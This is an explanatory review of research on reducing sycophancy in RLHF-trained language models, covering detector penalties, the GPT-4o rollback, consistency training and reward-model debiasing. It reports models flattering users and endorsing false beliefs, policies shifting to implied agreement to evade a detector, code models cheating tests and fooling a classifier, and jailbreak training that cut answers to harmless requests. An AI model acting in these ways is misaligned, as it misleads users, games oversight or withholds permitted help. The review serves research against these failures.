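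The remaining examples were open-ended. They included answers to questions such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone extremely happy, and comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, although its training data included no political questions.

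In the main test, the chat model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the system kept the comment with the highest corrected reward for each poem. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that, among comments on the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

They measured sycophancy by asking for feedback with no opinion from the user, after the user said "I really like the poem", and after the user expressed dislike. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive with each opinion than without one. The gap between the two rates is zero if the user's opinion has no effect, and 100 points if the feedback always follows it. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained with RLHF, the rates were 70% when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

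With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward but narrowed it with the penalty subtracted. With the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, choosing from more comments narrowed the gap even under the original reward, and the penalty narrowed it further. Starling had learned only from AI-generated preferences, which may have contained less of the human preference for agreement. Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that the model may have been too small to learn that preference.

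The experiment shows that a probe can identify a bias well enough to reverse its effect in best-of-N selection. But nobody measured whether the chosen comments were still useful, and a system could close the gap by selecting equally bland comments for everyone. The penalty differs from the minimal one that Shapira and colleagues derived, since it applies to every prompt, adds reward for responses with negative probe scores and sets its weight from the spread of scores.

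### When the policy evades the detector

Best-of-N only chooses among responses that an unchanged policy writes, and choosing from 32 responses adds at most about 2.5 nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can learn to write sycophantic responses that the detector misses.

A response that agrees with the user can do this in many ways, such as accepting a false premise without saying that the user is right, or leaving out the fact that would correct it. Suppose explicit agreement earns a reward of 1, implied agreement 0.9 and correction 0. The developer sets λ to 1, but the detector gives implied agreement a score of only 0.3. Explicit agreement then loses a full point, while implied agreement loses only 0.3. The table shows the optimal policies.

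| | Explicit agreement | Implied agreement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| β = 0.2, no penalty | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| β = 0.2, agreement penalty | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| β = 1, no penalty | 59% | 13% | 27% |
| β = 1, agreement penalty | 37% | 17% | 46% |

At β = 0.2, the agreement penalty lowers the average detector score from 0.90 to 0.34, but 83% of responses still agree with the user. At β = 1, the policy shifts much less towards implied agreement, and total agreement ends close to the reference level. A KL penalty can therefore make an imperfect agreement penalty safer, but it also limits what the policy learns from the rest of the reward.

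Good detectors still make mistakes. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* recognises both omission and implied validation, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That is accurate enough for comparing finished models, but during training the policy gains reward by producing the kinds of response that the grader misjudges, so those responses can become much more common than they were in the test set.

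In a coding experiment in *hacktrace* (2026), models lost reward when a simple text classifier flagged their code as passing tests by cheating. Later in training, 46% of the passing solutions were cheats, compared with 1.5% when the penalty came from the paper's own detector. By then the classifier tended to rate cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest ones. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on sycophancy, and cheating on code differs from flattering a user, but the model has the same incentive to evade a fixed detector in both cases.

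One remedy is to update the penalty as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new exploits during training and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing, the system allowed longer training and produced better responses than using the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits did not stop the policy from gaming it. The system can respond to an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, and a judge has to check every response for the penalised behaviours, which makes training more expensive.

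*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tries to avoid labelling beliefs as false. It adapts Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from survey research in which people give an answer and also predict how common each answer will be. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. The paper treats several responses to the same prompt as the respondents. Under the paper's assumptions, a response that gives the model's own answer scores higher on average than one that repeats the user's view, if there are enough responses.

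This theorem compares rewards for fixed patterns of behaviour and does not show which pattern training will produce. The method also rewards the model for giving its own answer, which may be wrong. It could discourage flattery without correcting a misconception that the model and the user share.

### Rewarding agreement by accident

Developers sometimes reward agreement while trying to reward something else. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony had the judge reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

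The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each, they trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a judge that emphasised the value, and another against a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was only 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing at 1,000.

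These effects are modest, given that the researchers chose the values to produce them. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. The results also suggest a limit to what rewording a judge's instructions can achieve, since even the judges that emphasised the opposite values lowered inappropriate agreement by only one point relative to the neutral judge.

The best-known accident of this kind is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous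 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

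Adding a signal with a small weight can change which response a combined reward favours. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above flattery, while the thumbs-up signal scores flattery three points above the correction. The combined reward favours flattery once the thumbs-up signal has more than a quarter of the total weight.

OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and trusted the positive user data. That data was a poor check because the model's reward already included user approval.

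The account does not mention the KL penalty as a cause or a remedy, and it gives no value of β. It attributes the problem to the balance of the rewards. The immediate remedy was to return to the old model, which also gave up the update's other improvements.

### A sycophancy score in training

OpenAI changed the reward to address sycophancy in its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to conversations that resembled real use for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The card notes that post-training affects a model's responses more than changes to the system prompt do.

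| | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main's share of sycophantic responses was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paid users. This is good evidence that a widely used model trained directly against sycophancy can be much less sycophantic than its predecessor. It is harder to judge how much the sycophancy score contributed, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. If the tests used the same grader as the training, they could also have missed flattery that the grader does not recognise.

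The card reports that GPT-5 is more useful than its predecessors, but it does not compare versions trained with and without the sycophancy score, so it gives no estimate of how much the correction reduced helpfulness, if at all. It also does not compare the correction with a larger β.

In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. It also discussed "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault. A developer who raises the penalty on agreement needs to measure this fault too, since a model that criticises every idea would score very well on a test for flattery alone.

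The remaining sycophancy is concentrated where a penalty on false beliefs is hardest to apply. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in conversations about spirituality. The classifier checked for frankness, willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. A grader can assess these without settling whether the user's belief is true.

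Personal information about the user can bring back some sycophancy after training. OpenAI noted in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this on 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A developer who penalises agreement only in conversations without such profiles may therefore overestimate how well the correction will work for returning users.

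## Training data and reward models that resist sycophancy

The penalties in the previous section require scoring each response for agreement during training. Developers can also change the training data, either by training the policy directly on examples of good answers or by training the reward model on comparisons that teach it not to favour agreement.

If a developer trains the policy on such examples before preference training, the resulting model becomes the reference policy, and the KL penalty pulls toward a less sycophantic model. For example, if preference training doubles the odds of agreeing with a false belief, the final rate of agreement is 75% when the reference policy agrees 60% of the time, and 33% when it agrees 20% of the time.

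### Claims that are true or false whatever the user thinks

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated prompts in which the user's opinion gives no information about the right answer. They used the labels in 17 public text datasets to create claims known to be true or false. For example, if a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, the claim that it is not positive is false. In each prompt, a user presented as a linguistics professor agrees or disagrees with such a claim and asks the model for its view.

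The truth of the claim and the professor's opinion are random and independent of each other, so the correct answer matches the opinion about half the time. A model therefore gains nothing by always contradicting the user.

The researchers also filtered out claims that the model could not classify correctly. They deleted the opinions from 100,000 prompts and dropped every prompt whose claim the model then got wrong. If a model can't separate true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training without this filter and almost perfectly after training with it.

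Wei and colleagues trained four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on a mixture of these prompts and ordinary instructions. They tested the models on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before this training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept the sums when a supposed mathematics professor agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected the sums whatever the professor thought, but the smallest model got worse and accepted every sum.

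The trained models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. The reductions were largest on tests worded like the training prompts. Training for more than 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again.

The training did not measurably reduce general ability. Scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points, compared with −3.6 to +0.7 points after the same amount of further training on ordinary instructions alone.

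Every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues considered also testing true sums, but their models could not reliably recognise them as true even when the user gave no opinion. The balanced training data should discourage needless disagreement, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

### Consistency training

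Wei's method needs claims with known answers. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer as the target. The developer adds a user's opinion to a question and trains the model to give the same answer it gave without the opinion.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training, which other researchers had introduced earlier, fine-tunes the model to write the same text. Let *x* be the plain prompt and $x^{+}$ the prompt with the opinion added. Averaged over the model's possible answers to the plain prompt, the training loss is

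$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x^{+})\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x^{+})\big) + \text{constant}$$

The consistency training loss is itself a KL divergence from the starting model. The usual KL penalty compares the trained model with the starting model on the same prompt, including the user's opinion, so it preserves any sycophancy in the starting model. Consistency training compares the trained model's answer when the prompt includes the opinion with the starting model's answer when it doesn't. It also takes the divergence in the opposite direction.

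The other version, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal activations instead of its text. It minimises the squared difference between the activations on the two prompts, over the ending that the prompts share.

The training questions came from science and reasoning benchmarks, and in each question the user favoured a wrong answer. The table shows results on MMLU. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on the plain questions.

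| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.1%, 65.9% | 67.8%, 81.4% | 86.0%, 90.3% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 64.0%, 65.3% | 73.0%, 79.7% | 81.4%, 66.4% |
| DPO | 66.1%, 65.3% | 72.5%, 82.9% | 73.0%, 89.6% |
| Matching text | 74.0%, 66.0% | 79.5%, 82.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 73.3%, 66.5% | 80.1%, 83.3% | 86.7%, 87.8% |

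Matching text made both Gemma models about 12 points more resistant without reducing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out much more resistant, gained 3 points of resistance and lost about one point of accuracy.

Training on the model's own answers mattered. Gemini's accuracy fell by 24 points when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. DPO made Gemini considerably more sycophantic when the preferred response was the answer to the plain prompt and the rejected response was the answer to the prompt with the opinion.

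MMLU accuracy measures knowledge, so these results leave open whether the training made the models less useful in ordinary conversation.

### How far the training carries over

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of consistency training on the same 1,213 questions, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two are Irpan's, and a third matches attention patterns. The fourth is a rate-matching method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose a suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion.

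All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion of the kind used in training. On Gemma, matching text and matching rates each removed at least three quarters of the suggestion's effect, and the other two methods each removed about half. The improvement was smaller for five other kinds of hint, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. On Llama, matching text barely changed how the model responded to these other hints.

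Moving a familiar suggestion could also undo much of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues placed every training suggestion before the question. When they moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its effect, and Llama trained to match text followed it more often than before. Placing the training suggestions at four different positions made the text-matching method work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the improvement for suggestions at the start.

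The researchers also examined a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between places in the text. They knew from earlier work that these heads carry a suggestion's influence to the answer. After consistency training, they reset the heads to their state without the suggestion, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that suggestions still caused. The training had therefore weakened this pathway without replacing it. The models were small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

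Consistency training also depends on the quality of the plain answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models that were already sycophantic and found that it made them more sycophantic but reduced cheating on tests. They suggest that agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy that works on almost any prompt, while cheating depends on the details of each test. In support, they found that the labels from a small and a large model diverged about ten times more for cheating than for sycophancy.

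### When the user is right

A model that has learned to ignore wrong suggestions may also ignore correct ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this by taking questions that the models got wrong without help and suggesting either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by nearly the same amount.

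This follows from the training, because a model can minimize every one of these losses by ignoring the suggestion. The suggested answer was correct in only about 20% of the training questions, no better than random guessing among four options. Even when it was correct, the target was the model's own plain answer, which often contradicted it. In Wei's data, too, the user's opinion is no better than chance. Real users are often better informed than that, especially about their own work.

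Whether ignoring users improves accuracy depends on how much they know. Suppose a model adopts the user's answer half the time before training and a tenth of the time afterwards, whether the user is right or wrong. In 200 conversations only the model would have been right, and in another 100 only the user is right. The training prevents 80 errors and loses 40 corrections. If the users are experts and the two numbers are reversed, it prevents 40 errors and loses 80 corrections.

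Gupta and colleagues tried a version of the text-matching method that used correct answers as targets. It kept the model's plain answer if it was right, and replaced a wrong one with the correct answer if the user had suggested it. The models stayed more willing to follow correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less.

A more promising method uses reinforcement learning on prompts whose hints are right half the time, and rewards only correct answers. Gupta and colleagues report that models trained this way in a separate 2026 study still performed well when the hint was right. They also cite research in which a model trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting useful persuasion. In another study, two 32-billion-parameter models trained much like the text-matching ones became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

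Irpan and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they used consistency training against jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests. After training to match text, Gemini complied with 2.9% of one set of jailbreaks, down from 67.8%. But on a test of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the share it answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Some milder training settings did less damage.

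### Comparisons that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly reward models and AI judges favour five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Because GPT-4o had written both versions in each pair, its habits were less likely to explain a preference for one of them. Three people judged each pair.

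The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of answer pairs. The AI judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. Replacing human labelers with an AI judge may therefore add a preference for flattery that the human labels did not contain.

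To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original preference. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few ordinary pairs added, lowered the models' average disagreement with people to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

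The average hides large differences between features. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

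Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For sycophancy, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models already rated agreeable answers less favorably than people did. The rise is well within sampling error, but the experiment still gives no evidence that the new data made the reward models better at judging sycophancy.

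The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. The winning answer was already better in other ways, so the reward model can often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the feature. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected reward models.

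Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect target for sycophancy. The questions expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the rewriter made answers more validating without going "over the top". Many of these pairs tested tone rather than whether a model endorses a falsehood. Of the 100 sycophancy pairs, 15 ended in a tie or a three-way split among the judges.

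### Making the reward independent of a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to stop unwanted features from affecting the reward without rewriting any answers. Ideally, a response's score would stay the same if only the unwanted feature changed. Testing this directly would require rewriting answers, so they enforced a weaker condition, that the reward have the same distribution at every value of the feature.

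Their causal reward model sorts responses into groups by the feature, for example by ranges of length. It then trains on

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + c \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in group *m*, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two distributions and can detect differences in spread or shape that a comparison of averages would miss. A conditional version of the method compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and does the same for rejected responses.

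In the sycophancy test, every user suggested the correct answer to a question but said they were unsure. The experimenters added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the preferred responses and ordinary dialogue, then trained it with PPO against each reward model. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase.

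| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Causal, unconditional | 62.64% |
| Causal, conditional | 19.78% |

The conditional version probably did better because the phrase really was more common in preferred answers. Suppose a perfect reward model ignored the phrase and gave every preferred answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0. Answers with the phrase would then average 0.8 points, and those without it 0.2. The unconditional penalty would count this gap as bias and push the reward model away from the correct scores, while the conditional penalty would be zero and leave the scores unchanged.

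The phrase may have declined less than the drop from 92.67% to 19.78% suggests, because a single response without it is enough to keep a prompt out of the count. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, these figures would correspond to its appearing in 99.8% and 96.8% of responses, respectively. The true reduction could be much larger if the phrase was common on some prompts and rare on others, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

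The test is also artificial. The unwanted feature is one fixed phrase, which a program can find with a text search. The phrase is always true, because the user is always right. A good assistant should confirm correct answers, but a model that stops using the phrase has become less likely to do so. The test shows that the penalty can weaken a link planted in the data, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will correct a mistaken user.

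The length experiment is more relevant to the choice between correcting the reward and strengthening the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained 56 policies with an ordinary reward model, using every combination of four KL coefficients (β) from 0.003 to 0.1, two learning rates and seven length penalties (including zero). They compared these with 60 policies trained on causal reward models at the same four values of β. When win scores were plotted against length, the best policies trained on causal reward models scored higher than the best trained on the ordinary one. Within the range of β they tried, correcting the reward therefore improved on combining a KL penalty with a length penalty.

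Making the reward independent of a feature can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to classify reviews, using data in which every positive review mentioned a certain topic. On reviews that mentioned the topic, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy from 70% to 99% for Yelp but lowered it from 74% to 58% for films. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the film reviews to 88%. A developer would have to test which penalty suits the data.

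### CausalRM

The methods above require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid this with a reward model called CausalRM. It splits the language model's representation of a response into two parts, one meant to hold what matters for the reward and one for everything else, and calculates the reward from only the first part.

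A second predictor is trained to identify the preferred response from the "everything else" part. The rest of the network is trained to make this predictor fail, which removes information about preferences from that part. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original summary, and further penalties limit how much information each part can carry.

To test the method, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each kind, so it did not indicate which response was better. The table shows how often each reward model chose the preferred response.

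| | Anthropic test data | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN's method | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Wang's penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On the Anthropic data, the added phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. CausalRM also did better than the two methods set up to ignore that phrase. In a separate test on mathematics, its scores varied less with response length than theirs.

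The phrase in this test does not endorse anything the user believes, so resisting it is only weak evidence of resistance to sycophancy. It is also unclear why CausalRM would reject a bias that labelers actually have, since it has no information about which preferences are justified. If agreement with the user helps predict the labelers' choices, the training objective removes it from the "everything else" part, and the model may use it to calculate the reward.

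The researchers also trained chat policies with PPO. On Anthropic's data, an AI judge compared the CausalRM policy with one trained with an ordinary reward model. It preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%, and the rest were ties. This suggests that the method did not reduce helpfulness, but the comparison did not control for length or measure sycophancy.

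### Why agreement is harder to isolate than length

An editor can pad an answer without changing its claims, producing two versions that differ in little but length. An editor can sometimes isolate praise in the same way, by adding a compliment before the same facts. But agreement cannot be separated from accuracy when the answer must either endorse or reject a user's factual belief. If the belief is false, changing a correction into agreement also makes the answer wrong. A reward model trained on that pair may learn to reward accuracy, penalize agreement, or both.

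A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and varying the user's opinion in the prompt, so that the same true statement agrees with one user and contradicts another. Wei's prompts and consistency training both do this. A reward model could learn from similar data, in which the same correct answer is preferred whatever the user's opinion. The data would need to include users who are right, because otherwise the preferred answer would always disagree with the user.

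This works only when the correct answer is independent of the user's opinion. A user who says "I think the answer is B" has given no evidence, but one who points out an arithmetic error has given a good reason to change the answer. Personal advice may need to take the user's beliefs and wishes into account. Training a model to answer as if the user had never mentioned them would make it score as less sycophantic on a test, but also make it less useful.
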